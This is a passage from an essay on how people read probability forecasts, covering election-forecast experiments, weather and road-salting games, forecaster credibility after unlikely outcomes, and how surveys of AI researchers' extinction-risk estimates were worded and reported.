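About 93% of the participants said they would vote, whichever forecast they saw. Because people give up nothing by saying this in a survey, Westwood and colleagues designed a game in which voting cost money. They recruited 1,171 people online, gave each of them $15 and had them play five rounds. In each round, a player joined one of two teams at random and could pay $1 to vote for it. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw their team's expected vote share and chance of winning, both of which the researchers had set at random.

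Players voted less as the odds moved away from 50-50. An advantage of 20 points over even odds cut voting by 3.4%, and one of 40 points cut it by 6.9%. Vote share had no detectable effect, though it may have had one. Its estimated effect per percentage point was nearly as large as that of win probability, but much less precise because the vote shares varied only between 40% and 60%. In real elections, too, vote shares usually stay close to 50% while win probabilities often don't.

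Misreading the forecast does not explain why players voted less. After each round they had to report the probability they had seen, and fewer than 200 ever got it wrong. Leaving those players out did not change the result, and players who did well on a numeracy test behaved like everyone else.

Staying home was usually the better choice financially. A winning player ended up $4 ahead of a losing one, so a $1 vote was worth buying only if it had more than a 25% chance of deciding the round. A vote rarely has that much chance unless the teams are almost exactly tied. Players don't seem to have worked this out. In a follow-up, Westwood and colleagues told players that their group had anywhere from about 32 to 512 people. The size made no difference to how they voted, although a single vote matters much less in a large group. Players seem to have relied on a rough sense of how close the race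 was.

Andrew Gelman doubts that such experiments reveal much about real elections. He and his colleagues accept that readers may not understand what win probabilities imply about vote share. But they argue that voting is more an act of civic engagement than an individual choice, and that its benefits and drawbacks are less clear than those of an economic or medical decision. In the game, voting is a small purchase that involves little sense of duty.

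Westwood and colleagues acknowledge much of this. Their game did not measure real voting, its electorate was tiny, and their imaginary Senate race lacked the news coverage of a real one. They recommend field experiments. They also suggest the effects could be larger in a real campaign, where people feel more loyalty to a party, but add that a candidate's strongest supporters may vote no matter what.

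The game gives little reason to think that forecasts hurt the favorite in particular. Players voted less both when their team was far behind and when it was far ahead, and the researchers found no difference between the two. If forecasts discourage both sides equally, they lower turnout without helping either candidate. The argument that forecasts hurt Clinton therefore depends on evidence outside the game, such as the mostly liberal readership of the forecasting sites.

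### Graphics and trust

Readers usually see a forecast as part of a graphic. Yang, Cai and colleagues tested four designs for such graphics during the 2022 midterm campaign in *Swaying the Public?*. They built their own forecast of 33 elections for governor and recruited 1,327 people in 15 states. Of these, 1,020 looked at the forecast before the election and 884 came back afterward.

Each person saw one of four graphics. One had 100 dots, each standing for a possible result. Another had a separate set of dots for each candidate. A third used shaded bars to show the range of votes each candidate might get. The fourth was an animation of balls bouncing down a pegboard, as in the American television game Plinko.

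After people saw an election forecast, their average trust rose on a seven-point scale, by 0.5 points when the forecast favored a Democrat and 0.8 points when it favored a Republican. Some of that increase may come from a change in the question, because people first rated election forecasts in general and then rated the one they saw. The experiment also had no comparison group that saw no forecast.

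The comparisons between graphics are more reliable, since the researchers assigned the graphics at random. People who saw the shaded bars scored up to 0.78 points higher on intention to vote than people who saw the single set of dots. Yang and colleagues suggest that showing two candidates side by side may make a race look closer. A designer could therefore affect people's intention to vote without changing the forecast. Intentions are weak evidence about behavior, though, and this group was unusually political, with 77% saying in the final survey that they had voted, compared with national turnout of 46%.

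Before the election, the most common reason people gave for trusting the forecast was that it fit what they already believed (25% of responses). Afterward, the most common reason was that it had matched the result (38%). Only 8 of 905 responses mentioned the forecast's probability. About 10% of the responses before the election suggested that the website had a bad motive, such as persuading people to vote for one party.

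Clearer graphics did not reduce these biases. The single set of dots was easy to understand, but it produced large differences between Democrats and Republicans in emotion and trust. The double set confused more people, but the two parties reacted to it more similarly. Yang and colleagues suspect that graphics that are easier to understand are also easier for people to connect with their existing beliefs. They chose not to recommend any of the four designs.

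Yang, Mortenson and colleagues were more willing to give advice after a second project, *In Dice We Trust*, in which 498 people from swing states each went through ten simulated presidential elections. Two of the ten forecasts favored the loser, and after each election people could choose which display to use for the next one. By the last election, 44% chose a short text such as "Davis wins 85 in 100 outcomes", 37% the dots and 18% the bars. In separate comparisons, people chose the dots over the Plinko animation by 66% to 34%, and the text over the dots by 56% to 44%.

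The researchers treat these choices as a measure of trust, but people may have picked what was easiest to read. Participants rated the displays as almost equally accurate, reliable and trustworthy. The researchers recommend starting with text and offering the dots to readers who like graphics.

They also tried two ways to protect trust in a forecast when its favorite loses. One was to exaggerate the displayed uncertainty, roughly doubling it in some versions, to offset readers' tendency to treat likely outcomes as certain. The other was to mark the actual result on the original forecast to show that it had been among the possibilities. Neither made much difference on average.

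Voting in these simulations followed the opposite pattern to voting in Westwood and colleagues' game. Among people who saw the dots, about 9% voted when their candidate had a 15% chance of winning, and 97% voted when the chance was 85%. The payoffs explain the difference, because voters finished one point ahead of abstainers if their candidate won and one point behind if the candidate lost. Voting therefore raised a person's expected score whenever the chance of winning was above 50%. The result shows that people can use an election probability sensibly when their reward depends on it directly, but Yang and colleagues rightly don't treat it as evidence about real turnout.

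### Wording a 30% chance of rain

In four of the five cities that Gigerenzer and colleagues studied, most people did not know what the 30% in a "30% chance of rain" was a percentage of. They could still know that rain is less likely at 30% than at 60%, and that at 30% it will probably stay dry. The meteorologist Allan Murphy and his coauthors made this distinction in 1980, writing that people "do not have trouble understanding what '30% chance' means" but do have trouble with what it refers to (quoted in Mylne 2023, *Communicating Probability Forecasts*).

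*Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities* (Ripberger, Bell and colleagues, 2020) describes later work by the psychologists Marie Juanchich and Miroslav Sirota, who thought that earlier studies had worded the correct answer too clumsily. Juanchich and Sirota offered a simpler one, that 30% of simulations predict rain in the area, and the vast majority of people chose it.

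That result is encouraging, but people may have picked the new answer because it sounds natural. The answer also leaves out information they need, such as whether the rain will fall on them or somewhere else in the area. Ripberger and colleagues say the correct meaning is rain "somewhere in the forecast area", but the National Weather Service's official definition refers to a particular point.

In a 2009 experiment that Mylne describes, fewer people misunderstood the chance of rain when the forecast also gave the chance of no rain. That makes sense, because someone who thinks 30% means rain for 30% of the day will be puzzled by a 70% chance that it won't rain at all.

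Ripberger and colleagues found that neither percentages nor frequencies, such as "3 in 10", had a consistent advantage, although Gigerenzer and other specialists often recommend frequencies. In interviews for the Met Office, the British weather service, people liked percentages and thought "1 in 10" was a long-winded way to say 10%. They were also more comfortable with "chance" than with "uncertainty", and some thought a figure like 73% was too precise.

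### Decisions about ice and ice cream

In an experiment by the physicist Mark Roulston and his coauthors, described by Mylne, participants decided each day whether to salt the roads. Salting cost money, but an unsalted road that froze cost more. Everyone saw a predicted temperature. Some also saw how uncertain that day's prediction was, and others saw both the uncertainty and the probability of freezing. Participants who saw the uncertainty made more money than those who saw only the temperature, and their profits varied less. Those who also saw the probability of freezing did no better, even though they could have used it to work out almost exactly when salting was worthwhile.

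In a second experiment, Roulston and the economist Todd Kaplan paid students for choosing the outcome that occurred. Students who saw only a single temperature chose the more likely outcome 68.5% of the time, and those who also saw the uncertainty chose it 85.2% of the time. The improvement was similar for business, science and humanities students.

Elisabeth Stephens developed an online game for the Met Office to reach people outside universities. More than 8,000 people played, using forecasts of temperature and rain to decide when and where to sell ice cream. Players who saw only a weather symbol greatly overestimated the chance of rain and did worse on average than players who saw a probability. An exact number worked better than a label such as "high" or "medium".

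Ripberger and colleagues reviewed 327 studies for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the parent agency of the National Weather Service. They concluded that simple probability forecasts beat single predictions "in almost all situations and by almost all metrics". The journal version, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* (2022), adds the condition that forecasters must present the probabilities well.

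| Finding | References in support |
|---|---|
| Grids of icons help people understand risks | 16 |
| People decide better, trust more or understand more with a probability than with a single prediction | 15 |
| Forecasters should put a number next to any verbal probability | 7 |
| Forecasters should avoid vague phrases such as "it is possible" | 3 |

The evidence is less varied than these counts suggest. The psychologist Susan Joslyn is an author of at least eight of the 15 studies in the second row, and another three come from Roulston, Kaplan and their coauthors. The icon studies come mostly from medicine. Mylne, who works on probability forecasts at the Met Office, counts any forecast that includes some information about uncertainty as "probabilistic", so part of the evidence for probabilities is evidence for giving a range of temperatures.

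The review also rated research quality. Studies of how people understand and use probabilities scored well, but studies of particular words and phrases generally scored poorly, including those on directionality (whether a phrase draws attention to an event happening or not happening). The least studied of the main topics was how different groups of people respond. Later guidance from the same agency, *Tailoring Probabilistic Information to Community Needs*, warns that too much probability information can overwhelm people.

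### Why the two fields disagree

The two groups of researchers partly disagree because they measure success differently. Weather researchers usually ask whether people choose better with a probability than without one. Westwood and colleagues asked whether people could work out a vote share from a win probability, which is much harder. The win probability in the Senate experiment did fairly well by the weather researchers' standard, since it brought people 10 points closer to the right chance of winning. Rain forecasts do badly by the election researchers' standard, and Westwood and colleagues cite Gigerenzer's rain study as evidence of people's "profound ineptness with probabilities".

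People may also be better at using uncertainty in weather forecasts than in election forecasts. People ignored the margin of error in the Senate race, but the students used the uncertainty in a temperature forecast to make money. Four explanations seem plausible: people get more practice with weather forecasts, they find out sooner how the forecast turned out, they more often have a decision to make, and they have no partisan hopes about the result. None of these experiments varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed, so the evidence for each is indirect.

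Westwood and colleagues suggest that practice explains why a 35% chance of rain makes people think of umbrellas, while a 35% chance of victory gives them nothing familiar to compare it with. They allow that voters may improve with exposure but are skeptical. The rain studies give their skepticism some support, because decades of daily forecasts have not taught most people the official definition of a "chance of rain". Experience has taught people that weather forecasts can be wrong, however, and it seems to teach them how far to trust one. Mylne reports that when a forecast gives a single temperature, most people assume a range around it.

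Quick feedback could help people learn, but the evidence for this is weak. In the dollar-a-vote game, players saw the result after every round and reported the probabilities more accurately than people in the Senate survey. But they were also playing for money, and the researchers asked them for the "probability", while the survey asked how likely A was to win. The effect of the odds on voting didn't change noticeably from round to round, although five rounds may be too few to learn much.

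The best-supported explanation for why people read some forecasts well is that they have a decision to make. People did well in experiments where they salted roads, sold ice cream or voted for points, and where reading the forecast better earned them more. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can use a 30% chance of rain without knowing whether it refers to a point or an area. Most people who read an election forecast have no such decision to make. They will vote or not for other reasons, so they lose nothing by treating a 71% chance as certain. Even with money at stake, though, the people salting roads rarely got the full benefit of knowing the probability of freezing.

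Partisan hopes affect how people read election forecasts. In the Senate experiment, the win probability increased people's certainty much more when their preferred candidate was ahead. In both projects on graphics, people tended to trust a forecast more when it favored their side. Ripberger and colleagues found four studies of this kind of bias, on subjects including gun control and climate change. More numerate people seemed more prone to it, which suggests that better mathematics teaching would not remove it.

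Partisanship can't explain every misreading of a forecast, because many people with no stake in the weather misunderstand a 30% chance of rain. It also can't explain why so many people gave the same figure for a candidate's vote share and chance of winning.

In these experiments, people had trouble converting one kind of percentage into another and saying exactly what a percentage referred to. They did much better when they cared about the event and could act on its probability. These results don't support the claim that probabilities are inherently unintuitive.

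### Which of these conditions hold for AI

People who read AI risk estimates get almost no practice with them and no quick feedback, and most have no clear decision to make. Someone who hears that the risk is 10% rather than 2% can worry more, but she has no simple precaution to take, like carrying an umbrella when rain is forecast. The experiments suggest that she will find it easy to round the number or ignore it. Lawmakers and company executives can compare the cost of a safeguard with the loss it might prevent, so the road-salting experiment matches their situation more closely than the Senate survey does, although they won't get daily feedback on outcomes.

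Partisan hopes may be weaker for AI than for elections, since an AI risk estimate isn't about which party will win. But people can have other reasons to want a high or low number, such as a job at an AI company or a long record of warning about the technology. If AI becomes as divisive as climate change, readers will probably interpret AI risk estimates in a partisan way too.

Two other findings matter more for AI risk estimates than for rain forecasts. Ripberger and colleagues report that people are particularly likely to misinterpret percentages for rare events, which is a problem for an estimate like 0.1%. They also report that people tend to read the same words as a higher probability when the outcome is worse. They give the example of someone who takes a "slight chance" of showers to mean 1% to 5% but might take a "slight chance" of a hurricane to mean 10% to 15%. The research on this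 effect is among the weakest in their review, but if the effect is real, a "slight chance" of human extinction could sound more likely than the speaker intended.

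## Experiments on credibility after an unlikely outcome

After the 2016 election, many commentators blamed a forecaster who had given Trump a 29% chance as much as one who had given him 2%. Researchers have tested whether different wording protects a forecaster's reputation by asking people to judge forecasters in made-up cases where the unlikely outcome happened.

### An "unlikely" lava flow

Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018), in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, used an imaginary volcano to test how an unlikely outcome affects a forecaster's credibility. In their first experiment, 291 people read online that Mount Ablon was erupting and that a volcanologist had estimated the chance of lava reaching 3.5 kilometers from the volcano. One group read that this was "unlikely" and another that it had a "20% likelihood". Two more groups read both, one with the word first and the other with the number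 first. Everyone rated the volcanologist's knowledge and trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the two ratings into a credibility score. Participants then learned that the lava had flowed past 3.5 kilometers and rated the volcanologist again.

The wording made no reliable difference before the outcome. Afterward, the volcanologist lost credibility in all four groups, least with "20% likelihood" and most with "unlikely". Adding the number after the word, as in "unlikely (20% likelihood)", did not protect the volcanologist's credibility as well as the number alone. Putting the number first seems to have worked better, since people who read "20% likelihood (unlikely)" thought the forecast was more correct than people who read only "unlikely". Wording explained about 8% of the variation in the loss of credibility and about 22% of the variation in how correct people thought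 the forecast was.

Two further experiments, about a flood and a forest fire, tested ranges. In the first, with 243 people, the expert again lost the most credibility by saying "unlikely", and "10–30%" did as well as "20%". In the second, with 246 people, "20%", "15–25%" and "10–30%" did not differ significantly in their effect on credibility. An expert who is unsure of her number can probably give a range without losing credibility. But all these ranges were centered on 20%, and none was as wide as the ranges some AI experts might need. Jenkins and colleagues also cite an earlier study of terrorism forecasts, in which people blamed a forecaster less for a range than for a single number.

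Stating probabilities as numbers reduced the loss of credibility but didn't prevent it. In the last experiment, where everyone saw numbers, the less numerate participants lowered their ratings of the fire expert by about 1.1 points on the five-point scale.

People's decisions changed much less than their ratings. Jenkins and colleagues asked participants whether to evacuate a city near the volcano and how much they would pay for home insurance. People offered more for insurance after the flood or fire, but the wording of the forecast had no consistent effect on either decision. Many of those who chose to evacuate wrote that it was better to be safe than sorry, but caution is easier when the evacuation is hypothetical. These experiments are therefore better evidence of how people rate a forecaster than of whether they will act on her next forecast.

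### Directionality

Jenkins and colleagues think that "unlikely" did badly because of its negative directionality, meaning that it draws attention to the event not happening. When the event does happen, the forecaster seems to have said the opposite. "Doubtful" works the same way. If a friend says it is "doubtful" that she will come to dinner, you probably won't set a place for her, but you may if she says there is "some chance", although both phrases suggest a low probability. A percentage doesn't point as clearly in either direction.

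Earlier experiments support this explanation. Researchers showed people a chart of possible outcomes and asked them to complete a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km". People tended to write a distance greater than any on the chart, as if "unlikely" meant "never". They still did this when a percentage followed the word, but almost stopped when the percentage came first.

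Another, simpler explanation for the volcano results is that people just prefer numbers. Jenkins and colleagues couldn't rule this out, because the unlikely event happened in all three experiments. Their earlier paper, *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty* (2017), offers some evidence against it, since numbers had an advantage there for low probabilities but not for high ones.

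Collins and Mandel (2019) tested the two explanations against each other in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*. They asked 258 American and Canadian adults to imagine consulting a financial adviser about a stock. The adviser said the stock was "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially, or gave it "about a 20% chance" or "about a 70% chance" of doing so. In the story, the participant bought the stock after a high forecast and didn't buy it after a low one. The stock then rose or fell, and participants rated the adviser's accuracy, how much credit or blame the adviser deserved, and how much they would trust the adviser in the future.

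When the adviser gave a low chance and the stock rose, people found the adviser more credible if the forecast used numbers rather than words, with an effect size (d) of 0.96. This is the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. When the adviser gave a low chance and the stock fell, people found the adviser more credible if the forecast used words (d = 0.80). For high chances, the format made no significant difference. Collins and Mandel repeated the experiment with 601 people, using 25% and 75%, and found the same pattern with smaller effects (d = 0.80 and 0.46).

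Directionality explains the results better than a general preference for numbers, which would have favored the numerical forecast every time. "Unlikely" sounds like advice not to buy, which looks foolish if the stock rises and wise if it falls. "About a 20% chance" is more ambiguous, because 20% might be a good reason to buy if most stocks have a smaller chance of a large gain. "Likely" and "about a 70% chance" both sound like advice to buy, so they differ little.

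In the second experiment, Collins and Mandel also asked participants what the forecast had told them, before revealing what the stock did. Participants thought "unlikely" conveyed a recommendation more clearly than a probability, and thought the opposite about "25%". On average they translated "unlikely" as 48%, so they didn't punish it for implying a chance far below 25%. That average is so high that some of them may have answered carelessly.

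Both teams tested very few phrases. Directionality predicts that "a small chance" should protect a forecaster's credibility about as well as a number when the event happens, because the phrase draws attention to the event happening, but neither team tested this. Collins and Mandel's story was also about a possible gain, and they suspect the results could be stronger when lives are at stake.

They recommend that experts separate forecasts from recommendations by giving the probability as a number and then arguing openly for the action they favor. An expert who says "unlikely" instead is giving advice that she can later deny having given. They were thinking mainly of intelligence agencies, most of which use standard lists of probability words.

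This is good advice for informing people, but the experimental results suggest that forecasters may lose credibility by following it. Suppose an event has a 25% chance of happening. Using the effect sizes from the second experiment, a forecaster who says "25%" instead of "unlikely" gains 0.80 standard deviations of credibility if the event happens and loses 0.46 if it doesn't. On average, she loses about 0.15. She would lose more with rarer events, because the number would help her less often. This rough calculation suggests why an expert who cares about her reputation might prefer vague words.

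### When forecasts keep missing

In all these experiments, people judged one forecast by a stranger. Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc, psychologists at the University of Washington, studied how trust changes over many forecasts by adapting the game in which people decide whether to salt icy roads. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the full results.

Students managed a town's roads for 120 simulated winter days. Salting cost $1,000 in game money, and an unsalted road that froze cost $6,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17%. Every student saw a predicted overnight low. Some also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a number of days out of 100, and others saw advice from a computer program on whether to salt. The predictions were off by an average of 3.3°F for half of the game and 6.5°F for the other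 half.

The table covers the 150 students who started with the smaller errors. The losses show how much worse their decisions were than the best possible ones, leaving out luck.

| What students saw | Loss per day, smaller errors | Loss per day, larger errors | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.14 |
| Temperature and advice | $127 | $459 | 2.21 |
| Temperature and percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.58 |
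| Temperature and days out of 100 | $89 | $320 | 2.82 |

Compared with the temperature alone, the percentage raised trust by about 0.65 standard deviations and the number of days raised it by almost 1. Trust fell when the errors grew, and seeing the chance of freezing did not make that fall significantly smaller, but it did help students keep making good decisions. LeClerc looked at a set of days when salting was the right choice at both levels of error. As the errors grew, students who saw the chance of freezing salted more often on those days (72% of the time, up from 64%). Students without probabilities salted less often (58%, down from 63%), even though a less reliable forecast was a reason to take more precautions.

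Early errors lowered trust in later forecasts. Students who started with the larger errors gave the later, better forecasts an average trust rating of 2.36, compared with 2.86 from students who saw those better forecasts first, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Among students who started with the larger errors, seeing the chance of freezing no longer made a significant difference to trust or decisions.

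Percentages also had a drawback. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students should have salted, but those who saw the percentage failed to do so 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only the temperature and 54% for those who saw a number of days out of 100. A low percentage apparently persuaded some students that it was safe not to salt. *Decisions With Uncertainty*, a review of this research, warns that the benefit of stating uncertainty depends on whether the wording suits the decision.

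### False alarms

The students who received advice stopped following it after an average of three days. The program usually recommended salting the roads, but on about 60% of those nights they didn't freeze. LeClerc suspected that these false alarms had ruined the program's credibility.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) varied how readily the program advised salting. It analyzed results from 354 students, who played for 60 days each. The penalty for an unsalted road that froze was now $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was 20% or more. The roads froze on 18 nights. Students rated their trust from 1 to 6.

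| Chance at which the program advised salting | Nights it advised salting | False alarms | Freezes it missed | Trust, advice only | Trust, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

Students generally trusted the advice more when there were fewer false alarms. The difference in trust between the top and bottom rows, averaged over both kinds of forecast, is a little under half a standard deviation. But students didn't necessarily follow the advice they trusted more. With the 20% and 30% thresholds, they made the recommended choice 10% to 23% more often than students who received no advice. The advice had no effect with the 40% threshold, perhaps because the program had missed so many freezes.

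Adding the probability to the advice raised trust only slightly (d = 0.26) but improved decisions much more (d = 0.76). Raising the program's threshold for advising salting from 20% to 30%, to reduce false alarms, had no significant effect on trust, decisions or willingness to follow the advice. However, even the program with the fewest false alarms was wrong more than half the time it advised salting. People might have trusted a program much more if it rarely gave false alarms.

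*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, an economics experiment with a similar game, supports the same conclusion. Firm advice to take precautions was less effective because it sounded certain, so each false alarm made it less credible. Forecasts that combined a recommendation with a probability had most of the advantages of each.

### Forecasts that change

Forecasters also worry about looking inconsistent. In October 2016, forecasters predicted extraordinary winds in western Washington State for a Saturday. By late Friday the danger was clearly shrinking, but they didn't immediately downgrade the public forecast. The storm weakened and moved offshore, and critics around the country accused them of exaggerating.

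*The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates on Trust* (Burgeno, 2022) describes three experiments that Burgeno and Joslyn ran to test whether the fear of changing a forecast is justified. Students were asked to advise schools to close on a Wednesday if they expected at least 6 inches of snow. They saw a forecast on Monday and another on Tuesday, made their decision, and then learned how much snow had fallen. The researchers varied whether the forecast changed from Monday to Tuesday and whether Tuesday's forecast was right.

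Changing the forecast reduced trust by 0.24, 0.34 and 0.61 standard deviations in the three experiments, which had 363, 162 and 158 participants. Being wrong reduced trust more each time, by 0.79, 0.69 and 0.79. In the first two experiments, students trusted a forecast that changed and was right more than one that stayed the same and was wrong. In the third, the difference was not statistically significant. That experiment was a harsh test of revisions, because in half of the changed forecasts the forecaster had been right on Monday and switched to a wrong number on Tuesday.

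In the second experiment, when Tuesday's forecast was 4 inches, students closed schools 9% of the time if Monday's forecast had been the same and 23% of the time if it had been different. They seem to have taken the change as a sign of uncertainty and become more cautious.

A fourth experiment, which Burgeno and Joslyn published as *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust*, used 130 forecasts based on a 2017 snowstorm. This time, among 398 participants, revisions slightly increased trust. Each inch of revision lowered the odds of a worse trust rating by about 7%, while each inch of error raised them by about 15%. Adding the probability of at least 6 inches of snow lowered those odds by about 20% and made errors less damaging to trust.

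Burgeno and Joslyn suggest that people valued the revisions as a warning of uncertainty. Another possible reason is that only about a third of these revisions crossed the 6-inch line, compared with half in the first two experiments and all in the third, where revisions reduced trust the most. People may not mind a new number unless it changes what they should do. This is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in other ways.

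### An expert who says 10%

Suppose an expert says there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The volcano experiment suggests that if the catastrophe happens, people will think better of her than if she had said "unlikely". But by her own estimate there is a 90% chance that no catastrophe will happen, in which case the finding would not apply.

In that case, Collins and Mandel's findings suggest that "unlikely" would have earned her more credit. Like the adviser's 20%, her 10% draws some attention to the event happening. Many people will take it as a warning, especially if she also calls for regulation, and they may see each quiet year as another false alarm. That would be unfair, because a 10% chance spread evenly over the years to 2100 is only about 1 in 700 per year, so a quiet year is almost exactly what she predicted.

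People may be more patient with an expert who warns about AI risk than the students were with the salting program. They can check a warning about tonight's roads by morning, but it will take decades to learn whether her warning was right. People will start counting false alarms sooner when experts predict dramatic events by a particular year.

The false-alarm experiment suggests that she wouldn't gain much trust by warning a little less often. She would probably do better to give her number along with her recommendation. For example, she could say that she puts the risk at 10% and argue that a particular safeguard is worth its cost at that level. She should include the argument because many students who saw a chance of around 20% did nothing when they should have acted.

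An expert who learns something new should change her estimate. The snow experiments suggest that she will lose less trust by changing it than by being wrong. But the students found out on Wednesday whether the new forecast was right, and someone who revises an AI risk estimate or timeline may wait decades. The students' trust in the forecasts before they saw the outcome is therefore a better comparison. At that point, a change had reduced trust by 0.17, 0.24 and 0.39 standard deviations in the three controlled experiments. The expert may lose a similar amount of trust without ever getting credit for being right.

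The AI expert's critics may affect her credibility more than any of this. Jenkins and colleagues paid people 40 to 60 cents in their first two experiments to judge a fictional expert, and students who did very well in the first salting game won about $5 to $10. The participants in these experiments had no political reason to dislike the forecaster, saw her exact words, and heard no commentator say that she had failed. If critics tell the public that the AI expert "predicted doom", her actual estimate of 10% will hardly matter.

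## Surveys of AI experts and how their results were reported

Quoted estimates of AI risk usually come from an individual, a survey or an organized forecasting exercise. An individual's number, such as Amodei's 10% to 25%, shows what one person believes. A survey can show how common a worry is among AI researchers if those who reply resemble those who don't. Forecasting tournaments and panels question fewer people in more depth, and some of their members have forecast well on other subjects. None of these sources can show that an estimate is correct.

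### What AI Impacts asked

The most quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys' methods that the 2024 results were "coming soon". But in November 2026 researchers were still citing the October 2023 survey, which is old for this field.

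For the 2023 wave of the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues emailed researchers who had published the year before at one of five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and reached about 18,500 of them. The invitation offered $50 and described the topic only vaguely. Of those reached, 2,778 (15%) replied.

Nearly all respondents answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that such machines would exist someday and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person also got one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The last column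 comes from the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025).

| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome of high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from human inability to control future AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
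| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

### How the wording moved the answers

In the 2023 survey, researchers on average gave a higher chance to extinction or disempowerment from losing control of AI than to extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, even though the second includes the first. The same thing happened in 2022, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) suggested that it could be noise, because different people had answered the two questions. Noise is an unlikely explanation for the 2023 result, since chance would produce such a large gap between the means less than 1% of the time. AI Impacts also suggested that a specific story can feel more probable than the general category it belongs to, which is a more likely explanation. The weather forecasters in St. Louis made a similar mistake when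 they gave a whole area a lower chance of rain than one point inside it.

On the first question, researchers gave "extremely bad" outcomes a mean chance of 9%, compared with 16% for extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances. The first figure should have been at least as high as the second, because "extremely bad" outcomes include extinction and perhaps other disasters. One possible reason it was lower is that people dividing 100% among five outcomes have to leave room for the other four.

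Adding "within the next 100 years" to the question left the median at 5% and lowered the mean by less than 2 percentage points. Either researchers expect nearly all of the risk to come in the next century, or many of them paid little attention to the deadline.

Wording affected the survey's timelines even more. Researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date for an even chance was 2116. Grace and colleagues consider the two milestones very similar and say they don't know what explains the gap of nearly 70 years.

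The most extreme example comes from a survey of the public by the Forecasting Research Institute. When people gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they gave it in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of being killed by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the first median is 750,000 times as high as the second.

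AI Impacts doubts that its respondents were so easily swayed. Someone whose real guess was one in a million would presumably enter 0% or 1%, not 5%, and researchers have observed the effect only once. This is a good reply for respondents who had a tiny number in mind, but it is less convincing for those who had no number in mind until the question asked for a percentage.

### "Half of AI researchers"

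In 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, gave a talk called *The AI Dilemma*. Harris said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that "humans go extinct from our inability to control AI". The website BroBible reported this under the headline *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct*, which omitted the 10% figure.

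The claim came from the 2022 survey. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers, and 738 replied. It split the extinction questions among them at random, so only 149 people answered the general question and 162 answered the one about losing control. The table compares three versions of the claim with the questions they match. AI Impacts published a share of respondents only for the question in the last row, but the medians show whether the shares for the other questions were above or below half.

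| Version of the claim | Answers to the matching question | Share who gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Harris: extinction from our inability to control AI | 162 | At least half (median 10%) |
| Another version in the talk: extinction from future AI systems | 149 | Just under half at most (median 5%) |
| The television anchor Lester Holt: an extremely bad outcome like human extinction | 559 | 48% |

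Harris gave the correct figure for the people who answered, but he left out "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" and spoke of AI researchers in general. The version in the second row attributed the view to half of "over 700 top academics and researchers". Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* quotes this version and calls it false. The attribution was wrong because fewer than 150 of the 738 had answered the question. Holt's version, from an interview transcribed in *Video Link* on the Effective Altruism Forum, was the most accurate. He said "nearly half", kept the survey's vaguer description of the outcome, and relied on the question with the most answers.

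Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* accused Harris, the physicist Max Tegmark and the historian Yuval Noah Harari of repeating something untrue. Critics also calculated that the 162 people who answered were less than 4% of those AI Impacts contacted.

That 4% combines two different things. The first is the random split, which showed the extinction questions to only some respondents. AI Impacts explains that people did not skip these questions. In 2023, an average of 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Asking a random subset makes the result less precise but does not bias it. With 162 answers, the margin of error on "half" is about 8 percentage points. In 2023, 661 people answered the same question, and the share was 51%.

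The second problem, the response rate of 15% to 17%, is more serious because the people who replied chose to do so. If researchers who would answer "10% or more" were twice as likely to take part as everyone else, the 51% who gave that answer in the 2023 survey would correspond to about 34% of all the researchers contacted. If they were one and a half times as likely, the figure would be about 41%.

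Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, was among those who ignored the survey invitation. In the Scientific American article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she said the survey probably attracted more junior people, who get less email or are keen to be heard. She also objected that it left out the leading venues for AI ethics research.

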